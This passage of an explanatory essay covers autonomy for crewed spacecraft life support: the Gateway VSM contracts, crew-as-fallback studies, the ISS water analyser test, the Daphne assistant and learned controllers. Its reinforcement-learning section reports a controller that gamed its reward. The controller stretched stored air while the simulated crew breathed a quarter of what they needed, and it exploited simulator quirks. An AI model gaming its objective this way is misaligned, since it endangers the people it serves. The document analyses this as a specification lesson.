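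The largest gap was in testing the VSM with the modules. Other organizations were still building the modules, so the VSM team had to test with simplified versions of the module managers and subsystems. Tests with the finished versions would come at the end of development. Dabney and colleagues acknowledged that the real systems might then interact in unexpected ways, and they expected the contracts to reduce this risk. The contracts could do so only if they described the finished modules accurately. On Voyager and Galileo, interface errors came mostly from poor communication between teams. Dabney and colleagues do not report how many requirements or contracts the VSM had, so it is hard to judge how much of the station's behavior the contracts covered.

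### Checking the station's schedules

The VSM would also follow timelines, which are schedules of tasks that people write and check on the ground before sending them to the station. A timeline can have many branches and parallel activities. *Implementation of a Stochastic Timeline Validation Tool Integrated with R2U2* (Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues, March 2026) compares three ways to check a timeline.

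Model checking would cover every path through a timeline, but the number of paths grows quickly, and 30 two-way branches give more than a billion. Running the flight software in a test facility would be very accurate, but the facility runs at real speed or a small multiple of it, so a three-week timeline could take days or weeks. The team chose a faster simulation that jumps from one event to the next, and added a few runs with the flight software.

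In each simulated trial, the program randomly picks start times, durations, resource use and command failures, using probabilities that engineers have set. Software called R2U2 then checks the events against the contracts. A realistic timeline produces thousands of check results per trial, so the team was developing reports that trace each failed check to the task that caused it.

Even 10,000 trials would cover at most about one in 100,000 of the billion paths. Engineers can therefore add rare values and make them occur more often than they would in reality. A command failure with a one-in-a-million chance would probably not occur in 10,000 trials, but if an engineer sets its probability to 1 per cent, it will occur about 100 times. This helps find only the rare failures that an engineer has thought of.

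The team found the contracts easy to generate automatically. That saves work, but if the generator uses the same database of tasks and constraints as the timeline, a constraint missing from the database will probably be missing from the contracts too.

NASA also intended R2U2 to run aboard Gateway and check the station's behavior as it happened. R2U2's version of temporal logic includes time limits, so a contract can require a response within five minutes, which the LTL formulas shown earlier could not do directly. Dabney and colleagues considered having a model checker explore every possible future from the station's current state, but rejected the idea because it would take too much computation.

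Most flight software uses a simpler check that compares current readings with fixed limits. During a SpaceX launch in November 2020, three propellant heater sensors gave readings outside their limits. Engineers found that the heaters were working and the limit was too strict, so they worked around it. On an empty station out of contact with the ground, software with the same limit could have switched off a working heater.

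### Fault management first, then 21 days alone

NASA planned to deliver the VSM in stages. According to Anderson and Badger, the first version would have full fault management, but only as much resource and timeline planning as it needed to keep the station safe. The final version would run normal operations for up to 21 days without ground support, even if equipment failed.

This order suited a station near the Moon, because people on Earth could write the next schedule in advance but could not respond to a fault during a communication outage. Fault management still needed some planning, since switching off equipment to save power can interfere with tasks under way.

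Twenty-one days is about a sixteenth of the 11 months that Gateway would normally be empty, so NASA did not expect the software to manage a whole uncrewed period alone. Twenty-one days alone would still have been a demanding test for a Mars mission, because a crew there would usually get some help from Earth, even if late.

### What became of Gateway

In March 2026, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman announced that the agency would pause Gateway in its current form and focus on a base on the Moon's surface. ČT24's *NASA plánuje vybudovat základnu na Měsíci za dvacet miliard dolarů*, a Czech television report based on Reuters, calls the decision a cancellation.

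In April, NASA ordered Northrop Grumman to stop work on HALO, the station's first habitation module. By then the contract was worth $1.9 billion, and the company was dealing with corrosion throughout the module's main structure, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026). NASA's Office of Inspector General estimated that Gateway would not have been operational before 2032, so even if the programme had continued, the software would not have been used in orbit for years.

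NASA has since found other uses for some of the hardware. In June, hashmag.gr's *Η NASA ζήτησε από τη Northrop Grumman να σταματήσει την εργασία* reported that the power and propulsion module will become the core of a nuclear-electric propulsion demonstration. In August, NASA and Northrop Grumman announced that they would turn HALO into three missions to test technology for the lunar base, including autonomy, power, temperature control and communications. It is unclear whether these missions will use any of the VSM's code.

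In October, NASA also dropped its plan for lunar landers to meet the Orion crew capsule in the type of orbit intended for Gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA*. The European Space Agency has not given up on its share of the hardware. Infobae's *La ESA deberá seguir colaborando con la NASA para pisar la Luna* (2026) reported on 3 December that the agency would ask its member states on 15 December to redirect 260 million euros, part of which would pay for a study of how to reuse Gateway's habitation elements.

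The most important claims about the VSM therefore remain untested in flight. No mission has shown that it can coordinate life support and power across modules from different builders, prepare an empty station for a crew, or operate for 21 days without the ground. Nor have the contracts been tested against finished modules in orbit. *Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of Autonomous Space Systems* (Badger, 2026) still describes using them to verify the spacecraft as a future step. Because HALO is unfinished, the final tests connecting the VSM to the real modules almost certainly never took place.

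## 2010 to 2026: the crew as fallback when Earth cannot help in time

The software described so far depends on people to handle faults outside its models. On the way to Mars, only the crew could respond to such a fault in time if it were urgent.

### The argument for relying on people

Researchers in NASA's human factors groups have defended this arrangement. In *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, Wu and Vera (2019) report on a meeting of 59 specialists at NASA's Ames Research Center in August 2018. They write that "humans are far superior adaptive problem-solvers than any current or foreseeable intelligent technology". In their view, software should therefore help the crew find and use information, while the crew do the reasoning.

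Crews rehearse their responses to emergencies such as fires, and slow problems can wait for advice from Earth. Wu and Vera focus on the anomalies in between, which affect a critical system, have uncertain consequences and require immediate troubleshooting.

They argue that most anomalies are "unknown knowns", meaning that the information needed to explain the problem exists, but it may be scattered over several data systems, or a person may know it and not think of it in time. The station's 2007 computer failure seems to fit. The shared "off" line and the nearby dehumidifier were both part of the design. It took weeks for anyone to link the two, but a person can make such a link without a prepared rule.

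Some of the evidence presented at the meeting came from Aquarius, an undersea habitat where NASA crews rehearse space missions. Steve Hillenius, a NASA designer, and his collaborators scored three problems from one mission on their suitability for machine learning, from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy). The scores ranged from 1.8 to 3.5, and the team concluded that none of the problems was suitable. That conclusion seems too strong for a score of 3.5, since 3 meant "possible". The scoring method also dates from 2017, before today's language models.

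The same cases show a weakness in the argument. In one, a laptop would not charge during a DNA experiment because a power connector needed very precise placement, and the crew found the cause only after consulting experts on the ground. This is evidence that people can solve unexpected problems, but not that four people can do so without help from Earth.

### Four people in place of a ground team

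Wu and Vera cite a study that divided decision-making on the station into 14 functions. Mission control performed 11 of them alone and shared the other three with the crew. The crew lack the engineering data that the ground teams use, so a Mars ship would need to carry that data and people who can interpret it.

Vera gave the meeting two examples of the work involved, a faulty valve in the station's cooling system and poor performance by its carbon dioxide removal unit. Mission control needed two weeks to two months to resolve such cases. If ten specialists each spent six hours a day on a problem for two weeks, they would work 840 hours in total. Four astronauts who could each spare three hours a day would need 70 days to put in the same hours.

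That comparison probably exaggerates the crew's task, because Earth could still do most of the slow analysis. But in both examples, the ground team began by working out how fast the problem was growing and what the worst outcome would be. Vera expected that with a 40-minute delay, the crew would have to start this step themselves.

The US Navy tried to replace people with automation on its Littoral Combat Ship, which it designed for a core crew of 40. Investigators found that 40 people could not operate the ship safely without overwork, and the Navy raised the number to 70 in 2016. Nita Shattuck of the Naval Postgraduate School modeled the crew's workload and found that some sailors exceeded the Navy's daily limit by an average of 2.6 hours even when little went wrong. When she added emergencies that occupied everyone for 12 to 24 hours, about 30 people went without sleep for more than 40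 hours, and the crew could staff only the critical watches.

Failing engines, insufficient training and interfaces that the sailors found unusable also contributed to the ship's problems. But Shattuck's model shows that sizing a crew for the average day is a mistake, and spacecraft designers could repeat it. She suggested adding spare people, but a spacecraft with four berths has no room for them.

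Automation also gives crews less practice at fixing faults. The station has roughly 1,000 failures a year, most of them minor. If software handled 95 per cent, the crew would be left with about 50, or 12 or 13 per person. Those would tend to be the hardest, and the astronauts would have had little recent experience with easier ones. Beard reports that a NASA focus group worried about crews forgetting critical parts of their training. NASA overtrains emergency procedures so that astronauts can carry out parts of them almost automatically, but this helps less with a fault that has no procedure. The software could leave some routine faults to the crew for practice, though this would take up working time.

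A life support fault may also impair the crew who have to fix it. NASA lists the risk that a crew with little real-time support will be unable to respond adequately to unanticipated critical malfunctions. Beard concluded that carbon dioxide could make this risk worse, although the effects of higher concentrations on performance are not well established. If those effects are serious, a failure of carbon dioxide removal would leave the crew less able to work just when they had to take over from the equipment. Software could then take over from the crew only for tasks that someone had already programmed, as one participant at the 2018 meeting pointed out.

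### Station crews manage a water analyser

NASA tested crew autonomy on the station itself in a seven-month experiment that was under way in January 2015. *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*, by Frank, Iverson and colleagues, describes how crews took over from the ground in managing the laptops aboard and the instrument that measures total organic carbon in the drinking water.

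Each water analysis takes about three hours. Flight controllers normally plan the analyses, check the results and diagnose any faults. For the experiment, the crew received software that recommended when to run and maintain the instrument, compared each run with past runs, and used a model to diagnose faults. It also gave them diagrams, plots and reference material that crews do not normally see. After each analysis, the crew decided whether the water and the instrument were normal and, if not, what to do next. They were to consult the software before calling the ground.

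| Who or what | Task | Correct | What the score includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew, with the software | Judge whether the instrument had worked normally | 14 of 15 | Recognized three of four abnormal runs |
| Scheduler | Recommend the next tasks | 28 of 31 | Missing or outdated schedules caused two of the errors |
| Comparison with past runs | Flag unusual behavior | 52 of 59 | Five false alarms, and two aborted runs that it failed to flag |
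| Diagnosis engine | Detect faults | 59 of 59 | Detected all four faults |
| Diagnosis engine | Identify the fault | 57 of 59 | Identified two of four faults |

The crew's score of 93 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because 11 of the 15 runs were normal. An astronaut who always answered "normal" would have scored 73 per cent. The abnormal runs matter more. The crew got three of the four right, but four cases are far too few to measure a success rate, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. The diagnosis engine's score of 57 out of 59 likewise includes 55 runs with no fault to identify.

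Both of the diagnosis engine's wrong answers involved causes that were missing from its model. In one case, the cause was a bad container of buffer solution, which the developers had never envisioned. The crew noticed that the run was abnormal but repeated the software's recommendation to check for water leaks. In the other case, a failure elsewhere had made the cabin too warm, but the engine had no access to the cabin temperature and attributed the problem to the instrument's chiller.

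The buffer container is the experiment's best test of human fallback, and in that case the humans did not correct the software. One case is not enough to tell how often this would happen. Wu and Vera report that some of the same developers later warned about users trusting imperfect decision aids too much, and urged designers to use training and the interface to make an aid's limits clear.

The software was more helpful with a fault it did cover. The instrument stopped during the crew's first analysis of a bag sample because the bag did not contain enough water. The astronaut used the software to find the cause, checked the bag, and called the ground with the correct next step. In earlier cases of this fault, the crew and controllers had needed several rounds of questions. On a Mars mission, reducing five exchanges to one would save almost three hours when the communication delay is longest.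 Frank, McGuire and colleagues (2017), in *Developing Decision Aids to Enable Human Spaceflight Autonomy*, describe the software as changing how astronauts coordinate with mission control.

Frank and Iverson's team call the experiment "a complete test of crew autonomy" because it used real equipment in flight, but they concede that it was small. The two systems had 277 faults and responses, compared with an estimated 13,000 for the station, and managing them took the crew at most ten minutes a week. Crews hardly used the laptop functions. Ground teams also still provided some support. Controllers could see copies of the crew's displays, and engineers changed the software's time limits after some calculations took up to six times as long in orbit as in tests.

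NASA has tested other parts of mission control's job separately. Controllers and crew reported that software that diagnosed the power system of NASA's Deep Space Habitat, a prototype of living quarters for future crews, reduced the controllers' workload and helped the crew understand what was happening. *Utilization of the International Space Station for Crew Autonomous Scheduling Test (CAST)* describes five sessions in which an astronaut aboard the station planned their own schedule. None of these tests required a crew to diagnose a life support failure, find power for a backup and rearrange their own week all at once.

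### Daphne in the laboratory and in a simulated mission

Researchers at Texas A&M University built Daphne-AT, an assistant that helps crews handle life support anomalies. It monitors data such as oxygen, carbon dioxide and contaminant levels. When a value leaves its normal range, Daphne-AT alerts the crew, suggests causes and provides a procedure.

Josan, Dutta and Abbott (2024) tested Daphne with 12 participants. Each had to detect, diagnose and resolve five anomalies with it and five without, in separate sessions with different but equivalent tasks. The researchers counted the anomalies participants resolved and measured the total time. They also used standard questionnaires to measure mental workload and situational awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on).

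With Daphne, participants resolved more anomalies in less time and reported a significantly lower workload. Their total situational awareness did not change significantly, although two parts of it, the demands on their attention and their understanding of the situation, improved. Josan (2022) had already concluded in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* that Daphne would be valuable to crews, especially for urgent, safety-critical tasks.

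According to Texas A&M Engineering, the laboratory participants were graduate students who worked in a virtual-reality model of a NASA habitat. The team then moved to the actual habitat, the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA) in Houston, where small crews live in isolation as if on a mission. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, 2022) describes a design in which participants worked first individually and then as a group. Each phase had three scenarios with Daphne and three without it.

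Texas A&M Engineering reports eight four-person crews, which included NASA engineers and pilots and each spent 45 days in the habitat. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports 16 participants in four missions, which may be the first half of the same study. In the habitat, Daphne did not significantly affect how long people took to resolve anomalies.

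Selva, who led the research, thinks training and experience explain part of the difference. The team had a limited number of anomalies to present, and the habitat crews had more time with Daphne and more chances to practice. If the crews had already learned the likely faults and procedures, Daphne would have given them little extra help.

The study may also have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. If the researchers simply counted how many of the eight crews were faster with Daphne, all eight would have to differ in the same direction for the result to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. Even if Daphne made no difference, seven or more would do so about 7 per cent of the time. The team may have used a more sensitive method, but "no significant effect" still does not show that Daphne had no effect.

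The choice of faults is the more serious limitation for judging the crew as a fallback. Both experiments seem to have used anomalies that Daphne's developers had prepared it to handle. It is encouraging that an experienced crew performs as well without the assistant on such faults, but a test in which Daphne suggests the wrong cause, as the station software did with the buffer container, would be more informative.

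Dutta (2022), in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, planned to study how the assistant's explanations and greater initiative would affect users, and whether information from the crew could improve its diagnoses. Such information could help with faults the sensors cannot detect. For example, an astronaut could report moisture on a connector, although the assistant would still need some way to relate the moisture to the fault.

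Document search can also help with problems that nobody prepared for. Wu and Vera describe a system that NASA's Langley Research Center and IBM built for airline pilots from manuals, regulations and incident reports. In a test based on a real incident, it ranked the correct explanations highest. But pilots did not always use the same words as the technical documents, and the experts who supplied training questions struggled to think of questions they did not usually ask. Language models have since made the differences in wording easier to handle. The experts' difficulty is a form of the broader problem of anticipating situations, since they had to anticipate what pilots would ask.

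### When the crew may overrule the software

The override that NASA's 2023 guidance requires can conflict with the automatic responses a ship needs for fast faults. In a variation on the station's 2015 ammonia alarm, the software stops the fans and closes the vents. If any astronaut can restart the fans with one command, someone who wrongly believes the alarm is false could spread ammonia through the ship. If the software blocks that command and the alarm is false, exhaled carbon dioxide will gather around the crew in the still air.

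One participant at the 2018 meeting cited the 2013 failure of a flow control valve in the station's cooling system and proposed that flight software accept any command within a given range unless carrying it out would cause a hazard. This is sensible, but the software has to decide what counts as a hazard. If that judgment is wrong, the software could reject the crew's attempt to override it.

Designers can reduce the conflict by considering how much time a fault allows and whether the crew can undo the response. Closing vents is quick and easy to reverse, so the software can act first and let the crew review the decision. Releasing stored oxygen into space is irreversible, so the software should ask the crew first if it can. In the example cabin, carbon dioxide takes about an hour to rise from 2.3 to 3 mmHg, long enough to wake an astronaut and explain the choice.

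Other cases are harder to classify. A hole twice as wide as the one in the earlier 300-cubic-metre ship would have four times the area, so the pressure would fall to the survival limit in a little over an hour. Software that controls motorized hatches could save most of the air by closing off the damaged module immediately, but it could also trap an astronaut inside. Designers would have to decide whether the software must first find out where everyone is, and what it should do if one person does not answer.

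### What an operator has to see in order to take over

An override is useful only if the crew understand what they are taking over. Badger, Hollaway and Taylor (2020), in *When the Eyes Don't Have It*, describe work on how people would interact with Gateway's autonomous managers. The station's long periods without a crew complicated keeping a person in the loop, since the software might have been making decisions for 11 months by the time astronauts arrived.

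A crew might find the backup carbon dioxide unit running and the main one off. A display of current readings would show clean air and normal power, but the astronauts would need to know more to decide whether to switch back. The items in this table are illustrative.

| What the crew need to know | Example |
|---|---|
| What the software changed, and why | It stopped the main unit in March because the bed was warming too slowly |
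| How certain the diagnosis is | The heater has probably failed, but a faulty temperature sensor would also fit the readings |
| What depends on the equipment | The backup shares a power line with the coolant pump |
| What the software will do next | It will switch off the water processor before the next pass through shadow |
| How long they have to decide | If the backup stops, carbon dioxide will reach 3 mmHg in an hour |

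Several participants at the 2018 meeting asked for this kind of information. One wrote that operators typically need to know about communication failures, the effect on the system, possible workarounds and timing. Mario Berges, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said that designers document a building from the top down, while a person looking for a fault starts from one device and asks, for example, which other outlets are on its circuit. A spacecraft crew would ask the same kind of question about the coolant pump.

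In the water analyser experiment, the program that compared each run with past runs used two measurements that the crew could not display, because experts had advised early in the design leaving them out of the display. When the program flagged a run and every visible plot looked normal, the crew could not check whether one of the hidden measurements was responsible. Frank and Iverson's team concluded that the crew should be able to see all the data the software analyses.

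Astronauts may also refuse to use an assistant they consider unreliable. For *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson interviewed three astronauts and twelve other spaceflight specialists about voice assistants. One astronaut wanted to control data and functions locally, without having to ask mission control. An astronaut instructor would use an assistant only in a supporting role until its answers became reliable, and an engineer said equipment in space has to work "ten times out of ten".

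Ten successes would be weak evidence that a system is reliable enough for lives to depend on it. By the reasoning used earlier for software testing, it takes about 300 uses without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one use in a hundred will fail. At the water analyser's rate of one or two runs a week, 300 uses would take three to six years, longer than a mission to Mars.

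## 2001 to 2026: controllers that learn

Learning is another way to reduce what engineers have to write down. They give the software a way to score the results of its actions and let it search for actions that score well, instead of giving it a rule, a model or a contract for each situation. Kortenkamp and colleagues took up this approach in 2001 because even small changes to their life support equipment, or to its goals, had required a lot of new code.

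### How a water controller learns

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to choose actions that lead to a high total reward. For the evaporator in the water plant described earlier, engineers might choose the following.

| Element | Meaning | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the controller can observe | Level of the drinking-water tank, amount of brine waiting, sunlight or shadow |
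| Action | What it can do | Run the evaporator or leave it off |
| Reward | The score for each hour | 1 point if the crew have enough water, minus 0.2 if the evaporator runs, minus 100 if the tank is empty |

Kortenkamp and colleagues used a method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each step it corrects one entry:

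new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state, and the last term is the best estimate available from that state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much one experience changes the estimate.

Suppose the tank is low, and the table gives 50 for leaving the evaporator off and 40 for running it. The program leaves it off. The crew still have water for that hour, so r is 1, but the tank is now nearly empty and the best estimate from there is 20. With α at 0.5, the entry for leaving the evaporator off falls to 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (1 + 20) = 35.5. That is below 40, so the program will run the evaporator the next time the tank is low, although nobody wrote a rule for this.

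The program must sometimes try an action that it estimates to be bad, because otherwise it would never find out if the estimate was wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Control Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, a 2024 paper, points out that such trial and error can break safety limits, and that some systems have to be safe from the first trial. A crewed spacecraft is one such system, so engineers train the controller in a simulator, where it can make thousands of serious mistakes, such as letting the crew run out of water, without harming anyone.

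### The first experiments

The 2001 simulator modeled four people and separate processes for air, water and food. Each step represented about an hour. The program controlled the energy supplied to each process, the crew's activity level, and whether to draw on the stores, which held enough air, water and food for 25 hours. In some runs the reward was one point for every hour the mission lasted, and in others it was the amount of science the crew produced. The program lost 10,000 points when the mission ended for lack of air, water or food.

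Kortenkamp and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, which starts with a population of random plans, keeps the best ones, and combines and alters them to make new ones.

| Controller | Longest mission (simulated hours) | Most science (simulator's units) |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 38 | 322 |
| Genetic algorithm, one setting throughout | 31 | 184 |
| Simple human rule: use the stores first | 56 | 324 |
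| Genetic algorithm, a sequence of settings | 702 | More than 1,800 |

At first, both learning methods did worse than a rule a person could write in one line. The genetic algorithm improved greatly once each plan could contain a sequence of settings. A redesigned Q-learner then found a similar strategy, but its results never stabilized, with one measurement giving 910 units of science and the next giving 496.

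### A reward that left out the air the crew breathe

The 702-hour mission shows how a reward can go wrong. The plan let the flow of air and water to the crew fall very low, raised it briefly by drawing on the stores, and then let it fall again.

The simulator's rules explain why this scored so well. At low activity, the crew return 95 per cent of the air they take in, and the air unit cleans whatever it receives. Without help from the store, the supply therefore shrinks by 5 per cent an hour. It starts at 4 units for four people and reaches a quarter of that after 27 hours:

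4 × 0.95²⁷ ≈ 1

The mission ends only if the supply stays below 1 unit for more than three hours. One hour's worth of stored air could therefore keep the mission going for about 28 hours, and a 25-hour store could last about 700 hours. The human rule used up the same store in the first 25 hours.

A real crew could not live for long on a quarter of the oxygen they need. The simulated crew produced about 1.8 units of science an hour, compared with 5.8 under the human rule. But the reward was one point for each hour, whatever the crew were breathing, because the designers had specified when the mission was over but not what conditions were acceptable until then.

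Suppose the supply must also never fall below 3 units. It drops below that level after six hours, so the store lasts only 25 × 6 = 150 hours. Most of the apparent gain came from air that was unfit to breathe.

A penalty is weaker than a firm limit. If each hour below 3 units carries a half-point penalty, that hour still adds half a point to the score, so the program will keep stretching the air supply. Choosing the penalty means deciding how many extra hours of mission would justify an hour of bad air, and a written specification requires the same kind of decision.

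Kortenkamp and Bell's *Simulating Advanced Life Support Systems for Integrated Controls Research* (2003) suggested measuring the crew's productive work instead. Shortages of oxygen, water, food, sleep or exercise would all reduce the score. That would discourage the pulsing strategy, but a controller could still allow some harm to the crew if that increased their work. ISAE-SUPAERO (2025), a French aerospace university, described a proposed doctoral project in which one challenge is to define and combine the objectives of a life support controller: crew time, energy, materials, risk to people and reliability. Somebody would have to decide, for example, how many kilowatt-hours an hour of an astronaut's time is worth.

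### Beating an expert in the simulator

Kortenkamp and Bell's paper describes a much better simulator, BioSim. It includes random variation, imprecise sensors and actuators, and malfunctions that a researcher can introduce at any time. It runs about 200 simulated hours per second on one desktop computer, so a three-year mission takes a little over two minutes to simulate.

Klein, Subramanian and colleagues (2004), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Control Life Support Systems*, trained a controller in the BioSim simulator to make missions last as long as possible. It found strategies that were not obvious and outperformed a controller designed by an expert by exploiting the simulator's nonlinearities, where the output of a process is not proportional to its input.

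Whether those strategies would have worked on hardware depends on whether the nonlinearities were real. Zeolite does hold more carbon dioxide when the air contains more of it, so a controller that saved energy by letting the level rise slightly before cleaning the air might well work on real equipment. But the water processor in the 2001 simulator could run on almost no energy for five hours without harm, then lost its ability to produce drinking water if the shortage lasted any longer. A controller could learn to deprive the processor of energy for exactly five hours at a time. A real processor would have no such exact limit, and repeated shortages would probably wear it out or kill its microbes.

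BioSim also left out much of what had gone wrong in the Houston water plant. It modeled processes but not individual valves or pumps, and it advanced in one-hour steps, so a controller trained in it could not learn to cope with a pump that took a few seconds too long to start.

Its default crew cabin was large, about 1,550 cubic metres. If carbon dioxide removal stopped there for 12 hours, four people would raise the level by about 0.5 mmHg. In the 100-cubic-metre cabin of the earlier examples, the same pause would add more than 8 mmHg. A controller that had learned to save power with long pauses could therefore be safe in the large cabin but dangerous in the small one. Klein and colleagues' result is good evidence that learning can find strategies an expert misses, but some of those strategies would probably have failed on real equipment.

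Another project applied learning to water alone. Quasny (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Control of a Simulated Life Support System*, reported that the learned controller extended the mission until something other than a lack of water ended it. A Texas Tech University thesis of the same title gives the mission length as nearly 450 days and concludes that the controller was effective, since a lack of water did not end the mission. That test is rather lenient, because a controller that kept the tank full by taking power from the air equipment would also pass it.

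In other fields, researchers have trained controllers in simulators fitted to measurements from a medical ventilator and a small bioreactor, then used them successfully on the real devices. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes a gradual version of this method, in which training begins on a textbook model of the vehicle and continues on a more detailed one. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (2025) describes tests of reinforcement learning on Astrobee, a free-flying robot aboard the space station. Moving a small robot is a much narrower task than running life support, and engineers can repeat it many times without endangering anyone.

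Kortenkamp and colleagues suggested a more cautious use, in which engineers let a learning program explore the simulator, then study the strategies it finds and write the useful ones into ordinary code. They could discard the pulsing strategy, for example, and keep a better schedule for the evaporator. The resulting software would not adapt by itself, but engineers could check it in the usual way.

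### Learning to recognize faults

Software can also learn to recognize faults without controlling anything. It learns from records of normal operation and flags readings that do not fit them. The program that compared the station's water analyses with past runs worked this way.

Equipment that works in cycles suits the method well. If the beds in a carbon dioxide unit swap every two hours, a year of normal operation provides 4,380 examples. *A generative machine learning framework for anomaly response in cyclical processes* (Ibrahim, Eshima and colleagues, 2026), from the HOME research institute, applies machine learning to such processes in the life support of a deep-space habitat. A generative model learns to produce data that resemble its training data. Engineers can use one to predict what the next cycle should look like, or to create more examples of a fault they have seen only a few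 times. The model has much less basis for generating examples of a fault unlike any in its training data.

The framework is for responding to anomalies, which is harder to test than detecting them. Engineers can use a recording to check whether an alarm was right, but not to find out what would have happened if the software had switched off a heater.

Even an accurate detector can be hard to use when faults are rare. Suppose one cycle in 10,000 contains a fault, and the detector catches 99 per cent of faults but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of normal cycles. The probability that an alarm is real is

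(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1 per cent

At 12 cycles a day, the crew would get a false alarm about every eight days and a real fault about every two years and three months. They might stop taking the alarms seriously long before the first real one. For half the alarms to be real, the designers would have to reduce false alarms to about one in 10,000 cycles, and they would need a lot of data from normal operation to show they had succeeded.

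Many faults will not be in the data. If a fault occurs once in 50 years on average, the probability that 20 years of records contain no example is e^(−20/50), or about 67 per cent. Records from other ships would add little, because only a few life support systems have operated in space, and their designs differ.

Simulation can supply the missing examples. Malfunctions in BioSim can be temporary or permanent, with three degrees of severity, so a program can practice on thousands of leaks and power losses. But engineers still have to think of each malfunction and describe how it affects the rest of the ship. Jones reviews Japanese work by Nakane and colleagues in which several learning programs controlled different subsystems. The programs could do most of their learning while the system was running, but they needed preparation for emergencies. The system responded to a simulated malfunction,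 but with a delay.

Physical models reduce the need for examples in another way. The equation given earlier for the carbon dioxide unit predicts how much gas it should remove at a given flow. A learning program then only has to learn how the real unit normally differs from that prediction, for instance because its sensor reads a little high. If damp zeolite halves the removal rate, the program can detect the large departure from the equation without having seen moisture damage before. *Operation-Aware Health Management for Environmental Control and Life Support System*, a doctoral research plan, proposes combining physical and learned models in this way. The plan is to test the methods on real data from solar arrays and a water recycling system at a NASA building in California, though this equipment is on Earth, where engineers could visit it.

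### Language models as advisers

A language model could draw on manuals and general knowledge as well as sensor records. *ARIA*, a 2026 preprint, proposes a design for a Mars habitat in which algae, plants and bacteria help recycle air and water. The design keeps conventional fault detection. Specialized programs monitor the subsystems, and a language model retrieves documents and ranks possible responses for the crew. The model cannot operate equipment itself, because a person has to confirm every action.

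The preprint illustrates the design with a hypothetical emergency. The carbon dioxide removal unit is losing capacity, the acidity in an algae tank is going out of control, and the crew cannot contact Earth, which is 19 minutes away by radio. The assistant proposes a single response to both faults. Carbon dioxide peaks at 6.4 mmHg and the algae survive. Without the assistant, the algae die before contact resumes.

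This is a useful example of a coupled fault, but it doesn't test the assistant, because the same people wrote the emergency, the assistant's answer and the outcome without the assistant. The preprint treats 6.4 mmHg of carbon dioxide as acceptable because it is below a threshold of 7.6 mmHg for impaired thinking, but that level is more than twice NASA's one-hour limit for normal operation. A specification for the assistant would have to state how much carbon dioxide the crew should accept to save the algae.

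Requiring human confirmation prevents the model from opening a valve by mistake, but it does not ensure that the crew notice a bad recommendation. In the station's water analyser experiment, the crew relayed the software's wrong diagnosis of the faulty buffer container. A language model can explain a wrong answer fluently, which may make the error harder to spot. As with the Daphne assistant, a trial should therefore include faults for which the first suggestion is wrong. There seem to be no published trials of language models on real habitat or spacecraft power equipment.

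### AstroForge's Solo

AstroForge, a Californian company that wants to mine asteroids, intends to let a learned system run a spacecraft. The company says that the system, Solo, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and that it reads about 2,500 sensors. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports that Solo will sit above deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input and state.

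AstroForge plans to fly Solo first in shadow mode, on a probe called DeepSpace-2 that will record Solo's decisions without carrying them out. An uncrewed mission called Autonomy-1 is to follow in early 2027. The company says this mission will need no commands from the ground after it separates from its rocket.

Aerospace America reported in June 2026 that AstroForge had finished assembling DeepSpace-2, about 15 months after losing its first spacecraft. The 200-kilogram probe is to travel with IM-3, Intuitive Machines' lunar lander, and then spend three to nine months flying to an asteroid. AstroForge gives the launch date as late 2026. The shadow-mode flight had apparently not launched by 14 November, when Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) reported that Intuitive Machines was still "laser focused" on IM-3.

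Shadow mode is a sensible first step because a bad decision does no harm. It can reveal false alarms and decisions that differ from the engineers'. However, it gives little evidence about rare faults. A fault that occurs once in five years on average has only about a 14 per cent chance of appearing in a nine-month flight. It also cannot show how Solo would handle the consequences of its own commands. If Solo would have switched off a heater but the probe left it on, every later reading comes from a probe with a warm heater.

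The layers underneath still contain a lot of conventional preparation. According to *Spacecraft Power 101*, AstroForge divides its power budget into modes, such as one for firing the thrusters, and calculates what each requires. AstroForge's separate description of its flight software says that the spacecraft turns off its main flight computers when power is very low. If Solo runs on those computers, it will be unavailable in one of the emergencies where a good decision matters most, and simpler software will have to keep the spacecraft alive.

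Success would still matter because it would show that a learned system can manage a whole spacecraft for months. It would be weaker evidence that such a system could manage a crewed ship, which cannot rely on safe mode as a probe can.

### Why a general model might handle what nobody listed

The best argument for general models is that they might diagnose faults that earlier software could not. In 2007, for example, damp connectors shut down the station's computers. A rule-based or model-based system could have diagnosed this only if someone had included moisture in it. A general model has learned from its training text that cold surfaces collect water, water corrodes metal, and corrosion can join two wires. Given the station's drawings and a record of the failures, it could plausibly suggest inspecting the connectors even if no one had prepared for that fault. It could plausibly also identify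 the burst coolant pipe that the earlier diagnosis engine mistook for a stopped pump.

Such models improved quickly in 2026, when the best of them solved research-level problems in mathematics and worked out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. They can therefore do more than repeat answers to listed questions. Far from Earth, a fallible model should be compared with the alternative, which is four tired people with too little time. The crew can also check some of the model's suggestions by looking behind a panel.

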